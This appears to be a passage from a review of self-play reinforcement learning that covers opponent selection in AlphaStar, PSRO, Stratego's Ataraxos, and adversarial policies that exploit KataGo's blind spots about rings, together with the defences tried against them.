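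Hill counted how often four tactics appeared. Defenders could spread out over the lanes or focus on one. The attacker could flank by sending units down both edges of the grid, or send two units one behind the other. To see whether both sides had to learn, Hill replaced one or both with players that acted at random.

| Who learns | Spreading | Focusing | Flanking | Tandem | Average game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
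| Both sides | 92.6% | 81.4% | 94.0% | 98.2% | 83 steps |
| Defenders only | 13.2% | 9.3% | – | – | 216 steps |
| Attacker only | – | – | 13.7% | 21.2% | 14 steps |
| Neither | 0.8% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 6.7% | 19 steps |

Each percentage is the share of games in which a tactic appeared at least once, and a tactic is more likely to appear in a longer game. This exaggerates the attacker's change. Per time step, the attacker used flanking and tandem about four times as often against learning defenders as against random ones. The defenders' change is more convincing because they rarely spread out or focused against a random attacker, even though those games were much longer.

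Hill's experiment shows that agents develop few tactics against an incompetent opponent. It doesn't quite show that development stalls when one side stops adapting, as Hill concludes, because the random players had never adapted. Testing whether the opponent must keep learning would require freezing a skilled attacker halfway through training and continuing to train the defenders. Nolfi and Floreano did something similar when they evolved new robots against fixed champions, and usually got excellent specialists.

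Hill also reports that survival time rose overall but with large oscillations, which Hill interprets as a sign of an arms race. The published curve illustrates the pattern and does not show data from a run. Even in a real curve, such oscillations would fit a cycle just as well as an arms race, as in the two-strategy game. Hill's own account describes a "continuous cycle" in which flanking leads to spreading, spreading leads to tandem attacks, and tandem attacks lead to focusing.

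The tactic counts are better evidence than the oscillation. At least 92 per cent of the final games must have contained both flanking and tandem attacks. If the attacker had been switching between the two, different runs would have stopped at different points in the cycle, and each tactic would have been missing from many of these games. The agents apparently kept old tactics as they learned new ones, at least over this short training. Hill reports no contests between agents from different stages or runs, so it is unknown whether they also became stronger.

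### Robots that box, chase and race

Recent work applies self-play to robots with realistic bodies, for which even staying upright is hard. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *RoboStriker* that humanoid boxers that learned to control their 29 joints directly mostly fell over before they could discover any tactics. They therefore trained a network on about 30 minutes of professional boxers' movements and restricted self-play to movements this network could produce. The robots also practised on a stationary opponent before self-play. The resulting policies worked on real humanoids, but human data supplied much of the physical skill.

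*Physical Self-Play* (2026), an announcement by the robotics company Skild AI, describes a policy that learned humanoid soccer by playing recent versions of itself for 140 simulated years and then ran on a real robot. According to the company, dribbling, tackling and shielding the ball emerged because they helped the policy score. The announcement includes no win rates or results against outside opponents, so it is evidence of new behavior on a real robot but not of general skill.

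Agents trained by self-play can keep developing new strategies after their measured skill stops rising, as happened in a game of tag between simulated humanoids. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to play both chaser and evader against its own earlier versions. They rated the saved versions on the Elo scale used in chess. The rating rose steeply for about 5,000 rounds of training, then stayed near 1,200 for more than 30,000 more. New strategies still appeared during this plateau, so someone watching only the lunges and dives would have missed it. The evader twice became better against earlier chasers, and between those two periods the chaser became better against earlier evaders. Hogg and colleagues think the two roles were trading advantages. The result comes from a single run with no outside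 opponents.

The most informative of the recent experiments returns to predators and prey, using small flying drones. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of choosing opponents over 13 generations, with three runs each. In a grid of results like a master tournament, pursuers trained against a growing store of opponents stayed good against old evaders. This was less clear for pursuers trained only against the latest opponent. The researchers then tested each method's final drones against those of the other two methods and scored the method by its success rate as pursuer or as evader, whichever was lower.

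| Training opponents | Score in the cross-test | Score from varied starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Random draw from the store | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Draw that favours difficult opponents | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The store also contained some hand-written opponents, which may account for part of its advantage over the latest-only method, but they don't affect the comparison between the two kinds of draw. Favouring difficult opponents made the pursuers worse at catching a hovering drone, because the sampling rule grouped hovering with flying in circles and figures of eight. Success against the moving targets made the whole group look easy, so the pursuers got less practice on the hovering one. When the researchers treated hovering as a separate opponent, the pursuers regained the skill.

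Sánchez Roncero and colleagues also flew the learned controllers on real drones without further training. The pursuer trained against difficult opponents caught its target in 27 of 31 flights, and the matching evader escaped in 8 of 11 flights against other pursuers.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that racing drones trained against a varied group of past and alternative policies had half as many collisions as drones trained alone. The drones trained against other policies also finished more than 90 per cent of their races against expert human pilots, whom they had not met in training. This is good evidence that they could fly safely near unfamiliar opponents, but the completion rate does not measure how often they won.

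Unfamiliar opponents caused more trouble in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025). Two drones trained against each other, mainly with rewards for reaching gates and finishing a lap first, and they took turns being ahead during training. In simulation, the better drone won 91 per cent of its races against drones trained by other methods. On a real track, one of those rivals flew so badly that it lost to every other opponent, but its three races against the better drone all ended in draws. Its erratic flying made the better drone crash each time, twice while clearly ahead.

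## The StarCraft II league and the choice of training opponents

In most of the self-play experiments so far, an agent's opponents were current or past versions of agents trained only to win. AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, also trained against agents whose only purpose was to find weaknesses in others. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the program was the first to reach the top league of a major esport while playing the full, unrestricted game.

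In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, and each sees only part of what the other is doing. Each player picks one of three races, which have different units and call for different strategies. Many strategies have a specific counter. For instance, an early attack can beat an opponent who invests everything in the economy but fail against one who prepares a defence, and a player who prepares a defence falls behind one who invests in the economy.

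### Strong agents that forgot

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared four ways of choosing training opponents. They measured each agent's strength by its Elo rating, and its forgetting by its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Win rate against the hardest past version |
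|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | about 70% |
| Past versions, favouring difficult ones | 1273 | about 70% |
| Half latest version, half difficult past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Agents that trained only against the latest version typically had an earlier version that beat them more often than not. Their rating hardly reflected this, because a gap of 21 points predicts that the higher-rated agent will win only 53 per cent of the time. Agents that trained against all past versions equally could still beat their ancestors but were weak, presumably because they spent most of their games on opponents they had already mastered. Only the combination did well both in rating and against past versions.

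These runs used one map and one race and were much shorter than AlphaStar's full training, so the ranking of the methods might change in a longer run.

### Three roles in the league

For the full program, Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents at once for 44 days. They periodically saved a frozen copy of each agent, and the league grew to almost 900 players.

| Role | Agents | Opponents | What happens after saving a copy |
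|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | 35% of games against current main agents, 50% against all past players, 15% against past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Continues training |
| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | Current main agents, or easier past versions if it rarely wins | Starts again |
| League exploiter | 6, two per race | All past players in the league | Starts again with a probability of 25% |

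Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat. Neither has to play well in general, so an exploiter may discover a surprise attack that beats all three main agents but would fail against a careful beginner. Once a copy of that exploiter is in the league, the main agents need to learn to counter the attack. Restarting the exploiters keeps them from settling on one kind of attack.

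In the shorter test runs, main agents trained without exploiters had a rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 84 per cent. Huang, Wu and colleagues later found that exploiters given specific goals were much better at spotting weaknesses, so the original exploiters had probably missed some.

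AlphaStar also depended heavily on human play. Every agent started as a network trained to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games, and exploiters returned to that network whenever they were restarted. A penalty kept the agents' choices close to human ones during later training. In the test runs, agents without human data reached a rating of only 149. The league could choose good opponents, but it did not solve the problem of exploring new strategies. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it tries aircraft, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the sequence of thousands of steps needed to use them well.

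The final main agents played anonymously on the game's public server and ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players. During training, they also improved against agents outside the league that had learned particular human strategies. This is better evidence of global progress than any result from inside the league. But human opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games did not measure how well a player could exploit it in repeated matches.

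### Choosing opponents by win rate

Drawing past opponents according to how difficult they are is called prioritised fictitious self-play. If agent A is training and the store contains the set of opponents 𝒞, the probability of drawing opponent B is

P(B) = f(A's win rate against B) / Σ f(A's win rate against C), summed over all C in 𝒞.

The function f sets the priorities. One choice, f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, favours difficult opponents, and a larger p favours them more strongly. Another, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents near the agent's own level. It suits struggling agents, since they learn little from losing every game.

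Suppose there are three past opponents, and p is 2.

| Past opponent | Agent's win rate | Equal draw | Favouring difficult opponents | Favouring the agent's own level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| Y | 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| Z | 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

For Z, the fourth column is 0.8² / (0.1² + 0.5² + 0.8²), or 0.64 / 0.90, so the agent will practise mostly against Z. If its win rate against Z then rises to 60 per cent but its win rate against X falls to 40 per cent, X becomes the most frequent opponent, with 47 per cent of the games. The agent therefore spends little training time on opponents it has mastered, but plays them more often again as soon as it forgets how to beat them. This only works if the estimated win rates are up to date, so AlphaStar needed separate computers to keep replaying the match-ups.

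The rule also changes the goal of training. For example, an agent might beat each of 99 ordinary opponents in the store 90 per cent of the time, and one exploiter 10 per cent of the time. Its average win rate would be 89 per cent. An equal draw would give the exploiter 1 per cent of the games, while the rule with p at 2 would give it 45 per cent. Training therefore shifts from raising the average win rate towards raising the lowest win rate against any opponent in the store.

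### Weighting an archive by solving a game

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, gave the technique its name. In each round, both sides find their best response to the average of everything the other side has played so far. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, write the update to a side's average strategy after round k as

πₖ₊₁ = k/(k + 1) · πₖ + 1/(k + 1) · (best response).

After 99 rounds, a new response makes up only one per cent of the average. In the predator and prey game, where each side kept jumping between its two pure strategies, the averages therefore swing less and less and approach the equal mix. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the averages converge to a Nash equilibrium.

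The guarantee applies to the average strategy. The latest best response may still be a pure strategy that an opponent can easily beat. With neural networks, one can play the average strategy by picking a saved network at random before each game, or train a separate network to imitate that average. AlphaStar's main agents were single networks that each had to cope with the whole league, so the theorem does not cover them. The theorem also assumes exact best responses, which reinforcement learning can only approximate.

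Karthikeyan and Pant measure the distance from equilibrium by exploitability, the sum of what each side could gain by switching to a best response. If predators always play A1 and prey always play B1, the predators are already playing their best response. The prey could raise their score from 0.2 to 0.8 by switching, so exploitability is 0.6. At the equal mix, exploitability is zero.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, use a game-theoretic solution to decide how much weight each stored opponent gets:

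1. Play the stored agents of one side against those of the other, and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which each side chooses one stored agent, and solve it. A Nash equilibrium assigns a probability to each agent.
3. Train a new agent against opponents drawn with these probabilities.
4. Add the new agent to the store, extend the table and repeat.

In rock, paper, scissors, suppose the store of opponents contains eight copies of rock, one of paper and one of scissors. If opponents are sampled uniformly, paper scores 0.85 on average, counting a draw as half a win, so training would produce another paper player. Sampling from the equilibrium instead gives rock a total probability of one third, however many copies there are. Every strategy then scores 0.5, which correctly indicates that there is nothing more to learn. Prioritised fictitious self-play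 does not correct for duplicates in this way, so eight copies of a difficult opponent get eight times the weight of one.

However, the equilibrium in step 2 covers only the strategies in the store, and an undiscovered strategy may beat it. Filling in the table also takes a lot of computation, because 100 agents on each side make 10,000 pairings. Karthikeyan and Pant add that limited computation leaves each new agent undertrained, and that retraining from scratch every time becomes impractical in large games. Vinyals and colleagues regard their league as related to PSRO, but they assigned opponents by role and win rate and did not have to solve for an equilibrium to train the agents.

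### Where games go round in circles

How many opponents a store needs depends on how intransitive the game is, which can vary with skill. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied nine two-player games, including tic-tac-toe, Go and StarCraft II. They grouped strategies by strength and measured how many cycles each level contained. The pattern resembled a spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle. There are few ways to play terribly or almost perfectly, but many ways to be fairly good, and these often beat one another in cycles.

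An agent of middling skill can therefore beat its latest opponent by switching to another style without becoming stronger. If the population includes all the main styles at that skill level, switching no longer helps, and a new agent has to become stronger to beat the whole group. Czarnecki and colleagues concluded that the necessary population size depends on the largest number of styles at any skill level that training has to pass through. At the highest levels, where there are fewer styles, fewer opponents should be enough. This may be another reason why human data helped AlphaStar, since imitating good players could let an agent skip some of the middle levels, where there are the most styles.

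Intransitivity also limits what a rating can tell us. The Elo scale gives each player one number and predicts A's score against B as

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

Three players, one who always chooses rock, one paper and one scissors, would all get the same rating in a balanced tournament. The rating formula would give each player a 50 per cent chance in every match, although each pairing always has the same winner. If the tournament had eight rock players, paper would get the highest rating without having changed. According to the spinning-top picture, ratings should mislead most at middling skill. But a very high rating does not prove that a program has reached the narrow top, since some superhuman Go programs lose to weak specialists.

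### Is the current opponent enough?

Recent experiments have given conflicting evidence on whether training needs past opponents. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) used PPO to train agents for a four-player card game in which the first player to get rid of all their cards wins. The agents trained against the current policy, against saved checkpoints from the same run, or only against the strongest of three scripted players. Each trained agent played 1,000 games against three copies of each scripted player, so an agent as good as its opponents would win 25 per cent.

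| Training opponents | Against random player | Against greedy player | Against strongest scripted player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Saved checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Strongest scripted player only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training against the current policy gave the best results in every comparison, including those with a second learning algorithm. Patwa suggests that training against earlier checkpoints wastes games on mistakes the agent has already learned to exploit.

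The advantage over checkpoints is small. With 1,000 games per agent, the 2.9-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points from sampling alone, and Patwa trained only one agent per method. Agents trained against the current policy also learned from all four seats at the table, so they got roughly four times as much experience per game as those trained against the scripted player, which learned from one seat. The checkpoint agents may also have learned from only one. Training lasted only 320,000 games, which may be too few for forgetting to become a serious problem.

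Patwa's result is less of a challenge to archives than it may seem. AlphaStar's tests also found that agents trained against the latest version had much higher ratings than those trained only against past versions. But the agents trained against the latest version were weak against their most difficult ancestors, and Patwa did not report a test of that kind.

Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) did look for forgetting in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, which simulated two wind turbines, one behind the other. A controller could turn the turbines slightly out of the wind to keep the front one's wake away from the rear one. An adversary falsified the sensor readings, within fixed limits, to reduce the turbines' power output. The researchers trained controllers against the latest adversary only, against a pool of all past adversaries and ordinary noise,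 or against an adversary that learned at the same time.

Training against the latest adversary produced the best controller. In its worst test, it produced 7.9 per cent more power than turbines that simply faced the wind. A controller trained on random sensor noise lost 39 per cent in its worst test.

But this was the seventh controller in its series, and Quick and colleagues chose it because it had the best average performance against all the adversaries from its own training method. The sixth had lost the ability to handle ordinary noise, and the ninth did badly even when the sensors were accurate. Controllers trained against the pool did best with accurate sensors in nearly every round until they too lost earlier abilities, after the eighth. An engineer who kept the last controller from the winning method could have ended up with a poor one. The stored adversaries were therefore useful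 for selecting a controller, even though training against all of them did not produce the best one. Quick and colleagues also warn that another random start would almost certainly give different results.

Training against past opponents had a clearer advantage with longer training in Gavin and Bronz (2026), *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Three simulated drones tried to catch a fourth, and each side trained for five billion steps. One version faced only the latest opponent, while the other played half its games against the latest opponent and half against past ones, sampled with weights given by f(x) = (1 − x)².

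| Pursuers trained against | Catch rate against evader trained on latest opponent | Catch rate against evader trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Latest opponent only | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Mixture of latest and difficult past opponents | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The first column is more impressive because the pursuers trained on the mixture did much better even against an evader from the other method. The comparison appears to rest on one trained policy per method, but the difference is large and agrees with the cross-test of pursuit drones by Sánchez Roncero and colleagues. Neither study supports dropping the current opponent, and the successful training in StarCraft and in Gavin and Bronz's drones used both the current opponent and a weighted store of opponents.

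### Ataraxos and self-play that settles down

Stratego is a difficult test for self-play without a store. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. A player who always uses the same arrangement or never bluffs is predictable, so good play has to be partly random. As in the two-strategy game, a learner that keeps training toward the best response to its current strategy can cycle through the same strategies.

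*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that learned by playing itself, without human games or a league. In 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing one and drawing four. Its training took about 163 million games and cost less than $8,000. DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, did not reach the level of the best human players, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that it cost at least $3 million to train.

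They attribute the stability of training to a balance between the size of each policy update and the strength of regularisation, here a pull towards random play. For example, the training objective penalises the policy for choosing moves differently from one that picks a movable piece at random and then a random move for that piece.

A small addition to the earlier predator and prey calculation shows why the balance matters. There, x and y measured how far each side was from the equal mix, and simultaneous gradient steps of size η made the two sides spiral outwards. If a pull of strength τ draws both back towards the equal mix, the updates become

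x → (1 − ητ)x + 1.2ηy

y → (1 − ητ)y − 1.2ηx

Each step now multiplies x² + y² by (1 − ητ)² + 1.44η². The spiral turns inwards if this factor is below 1, which requires η to be less than 2τ / (τ² + 1.44).

| Step size η | Pull τ | Factor per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.014 | Spirals outwards |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.975 | Settles |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.004 | Spirals outwards |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.999 | Settles slowly |

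In this game, the pull toward random play happens to point exactly at the equilibrium. In Stratego, random play is terrible, so a strong pull keeps the program from playing well. The pull has to weaken during training, and the third row shows what can happen if the steps do not shrink too. Ataraxos therefore started with large updates and strong regularisation and gradually reduced both.

The speed of this reduction mattered too. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the regularisation too slowly, the program remained underdeveloped. When they weakened it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play lost its randomness, after which it learned little and was often easy to exploit. Patwa saw a milder version of this in Big 2, where rewarding some randomness raised the win rate against the strongest scripted player from 37.1 to 43.5 per cent, but rewarding it twice as much raised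 the rate to only 39.7 per cent. The size of this reward made a bigger difference there than the choice between current and past opponents.

Before each move, Ataraxos guessed the opponent's hidden pieces, played out possible continuations and used the results to adjust its trained policy's choice. Its own policy controlled both sides in those continuations, so this search could also overfit to an opponent. The search normally kept its choice close to the trained policy. Without that restraint, the rating fell from 2218 to 1733, well below the 2095 that the policy achieved with no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search was exploiting peculiarities of its own policy that other opponents did not share.

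They also warn that Elo is a flawed measure for Stratego, because randomness can compress the margins between players. If A is rated 100 points above B and B 100 above C, Elo predicts that A will score 64 per cent against B and 76 per cent against C. In Stratego, A's score against C may be lower than that, even without a cycle.

Ataraxos shows that self-play without an archive of past opponents can reach superhuman strength in a game with a great deal of hidden information. An archive might still have helped, since none of the ablations tested adding one. The match against Niemeijer was a tougher test than AlphaStar's anonymous games in one respect, because he knew that the program would not adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses, with extra pay for each win or draw. But 20 games are very few for finding a rare weakness, and an AI trained to attack the same frozen program could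 play millions.

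## Go programs beaten by weaker but specialised opponents

An adversarial policy is an agent trained only to beat one fixed opponent, called the victim. Researchers have used adversarial policies to attack simulated robots and the strongest public Go program. These attacks test whether an agent that beats every opponent it met in training is also strong against all others. The cross-test exposed the weakness of the predator that spun on the spot by chance, when it paired the predator with the prey that fooled it. Training an adversarial policy is a deliberate search for such a weakness.

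### Winning by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked the humanoids and ants that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. They froze each victim's weights, as engineers usually do with a safety-critical system once they have validated it. The adversary's task therefore no longer changed, which made it an ordinary learning problem. The adversary could not see the victim's weights and got a reward only for the result of each game. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of what its victims had needed.

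The clearest result came from the game in which a blocker tries to stop a runner. A normal blocker, trained by self-play, won 47 per cent of its games. The adversary won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the runner by replacing the adversary's position in the runner's input with a typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99 per cent of its games against the adversary. It did worse than before against the normal blocker, losing 78 per cent. The adversary's wins therefore depended on the runner seeing it. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain them, because opponents that moved at random or not at all beat the runner less than 1 per cent of the time.

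The attack worked less well in sumo, where an adversary that falls over loses. One adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and its victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games. Against two other humanoid victims, adversaries won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, fewer than the best normal opponents won. Attacks on ants mostly failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of their input, and a humanoid's joints add more numbers to that input than an ant's do. But an ant is also much harder to knock over, which could also explain the difference.

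Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10 per cent. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against the normal blocker, while one trained against both lost less of it. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries, which beat both retrained runners at least as often as the original adversary had beaten the original runner. The new adversaries tripped the runners by lying in their way. Gleave and colleagues found this mildly encouraging, because confusing the runners was apparently no longer enough to beat them.

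### A superhuman program that loses to a bad player

These victims were clumsy, so a much stronger agent might not have such weaknesses. KataGo, an open-source Go program, was a good test of this. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and KataGo then searches possible continuations to refine its choice. Search size is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

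In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo. Each adversary learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary did. An untrained player would lose every game against the full program, so training began against an early version of KataGo, moved on to later versions, and then let KataGo search more.

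The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. It also beat the unpatched version in 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than any human. At 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The adversary used 600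 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that its training took 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but human amateurs beat the adversary. KataGo, amateurs and the adversary therefore form a circle in which each beats the next. Wang and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with the spinning-top picture, in which Go should contain few such circles at the highest levels. The picture may still describe players who try to beat everybody. Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce a player like the adversary.

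People can learn the adversary's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026) reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone head start from it. Shin also had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Observers had not expected him to win even on those terms, which suggests how strong KataGo is against normal play.

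### Why KataGo misjudges rings

In most of the games it lost, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was over 99 per cent until shortly before its ring of stones was captured, often until one move before. A person would have captured the small group inside the ring first.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, gave an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the later defences. Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the network is trained on few of them. They also come in an enormous number of variants, which differ in features such as the size of the ring, the state of the group inside and the empty points around each group. What the network learns from ordinary fights between large groups apparently does not carry over well enough to rings.

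Self-play does little to correct this. Both players use the same network, so neither detects that the other's ring is in danger. Neither exploits the mistake, so the training data contain few examples of the losses it can cause.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activations for a position containing a ring and for the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The clearest difference appeared in a few channels of one layer, and training against ring positions altered the same channels. This fits a specific gap in what the network recognises better than it fits a general weakness in its play.

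Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both also superhuman. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against such programs. Human players have also used ring attacks to beat both programs and others.

### Three attempts at a repair

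In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. They attacked each defended program with newly trained adversaries, which always used 600 visits per move.

| Victim | Adversary | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's share of victim's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | – | 97% | – | 10% |
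| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Last adversary in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Separately trained adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Transformer program | New ring attack | – | – | 78% | 467% |

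The visits in the table are the victim's. The shares include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the new one started from. Tseng and colleagues re-estimated the compute used to train KataGo, so the original attack's share is 10 per cent here but 14 per cent in the earlier paper.

KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence in December 2022, by starting a small fraction of self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Tseng and colleagues found two ways to beat the December 2023 network. One was a new ring attack. In the other, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stopped it from recapturing. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training, and by May 2024 the attacks won 3 and 0 per cent of games respectively in the same tests. Another ring adversary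 then beat the May network.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the victim and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then the adversary trained against the updated victim.

The final victim had made historical progress without becoming robust to new opponents. With a modest amount of search, each victim could beat the adversaries of all earlier rounds, and adversaries could usually beat earlier victims. A master tournament would have shown progress on both sides, as in a successful arms race. But the final victim still lost most of its games to the last adversary at 4,096 visits. It also lost to an adversary that started from an early checkpoint and had never met the intermediate victims. The repairs also seem to have weakened its ordinary play, since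 the original KataGo won 66 per cent of their games when both used 4,096 visits.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board through small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suspected that this made large rings hard to judge. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with one and estimated that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. A ring adversary still beat it when it used twice as many visits. The compute used for the attack was not small compared with the amount used to train the victim, which had trained only briefly, so the result is better evidence about the cause of the weakness than about how much compute is needed to exploit it.

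### Defences in 2025 and 2026

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) reports better results from ResTNet, a design that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. With ResTNet, the measured success rate of the ring attack fell from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent, and the program also became stronger at ordinary Go. However, the measurement used 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied. It shows resistance to a known attack, which KataGo's earlier repairs had also achieved before new adversaries defeated them.

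KataGo switched to transformers in 2026, including them in an official release in July and using them in its main training run from August. The transformer networks are stronger than all its previous ones, but the published ratings come only from games between KataGo networks. Such games rarely contain the positions that an adversary would aim for, so a higher rating doesn't show whether ring attacks still work. The earlier transformer program failed, which is a reason not to assume that the new design has solved the problem.

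Retraining has also failed in settings with more than two parties. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a victim retrained against three adversarial agents lost its robustness when it faced a different number of retrained attackers.

### Are the gaps endless or just rare?

The pessimistic reading is that self-play leaves weaknesses that further rounds of attack and repair do not remove. If so, each repaired program should lose to a new adversary that takes similar effort to find, often through a variant of the earlier attack. The optimistic reading is that the weaknesses are rare and hard to find, and that a program can correct its mistakes by searching longer. If so, repairs should make successful attacks harder to find, and the adversary's win rate should fall sharply as the victim searches more.

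The amount of compute these attacks needed gives some support to both views. Relative to the victim's training, beating the KataGo of May 2024 took no more compute than beating the original. The new adversary built on an earlier one and so needed only 293 more days of training on a single graphics processor, which means attackers can evidently accumulate knowledge too. But its win rate at 4,096 visits was 75 per cent, compared with 97 per cent in the attack on the original, and Wang and colleagues had already found that each percentage point took more compute against a repaired network.

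The separately trained adversary in the nine-round experiment fits both predictions. When the repaired victim used 256 visits, this adversary learned to beat it sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the original KataGo. When the victim used 4,096 visits, the adversary's progress stalled at 4 per cent.

More search helped against every adversary, but by very different amounts. The gift attack depends on a blind spot only two or three moves deep, so search can find the mistake fairly easily. Ring attacks are harder to counter with search. Tseng and colleagues found that the victims needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves, even though those adversaries were far worse at Go.

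The ring weakness was hard to discover. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. But that difficulty offers little protection once somebody has published the method, because a person can then use it without any training run.

The pessimistic reading fits rings better, since the weakness survived nine rounds of repair and more than a year of special training in KataGo, while the optimistic reading fits the gift attack. Neither result shows that a program could never become robust. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as repairing the victim, so nine rounds covered only a few of the many possible rings. KataGo also learned by plain self-play. A league with exploiters, like AlphaStar's, might have discovered rings during training, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying such methods.

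### What a trained adversary measures

A single frozen agent's exploitability is how much a best response to it would score above the value of the game, which is the score when both sides play perfectly. If Go players alternate colours, no opponent could win more than 50 per cent of games against a perfect player. If an adversary wins 97 per cent, its victim's exploitability is therefore at least 47 percentage points, and a better adversary might win even more.

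A tournament among existing agents can miss the weakness, just as it would miss A1's weakness in the two-strategy game if none of the prey played B2. The worst result in a tournament is also a lower bound, but it may be a very weak one because nobody trained those opponents to exploit this agent.

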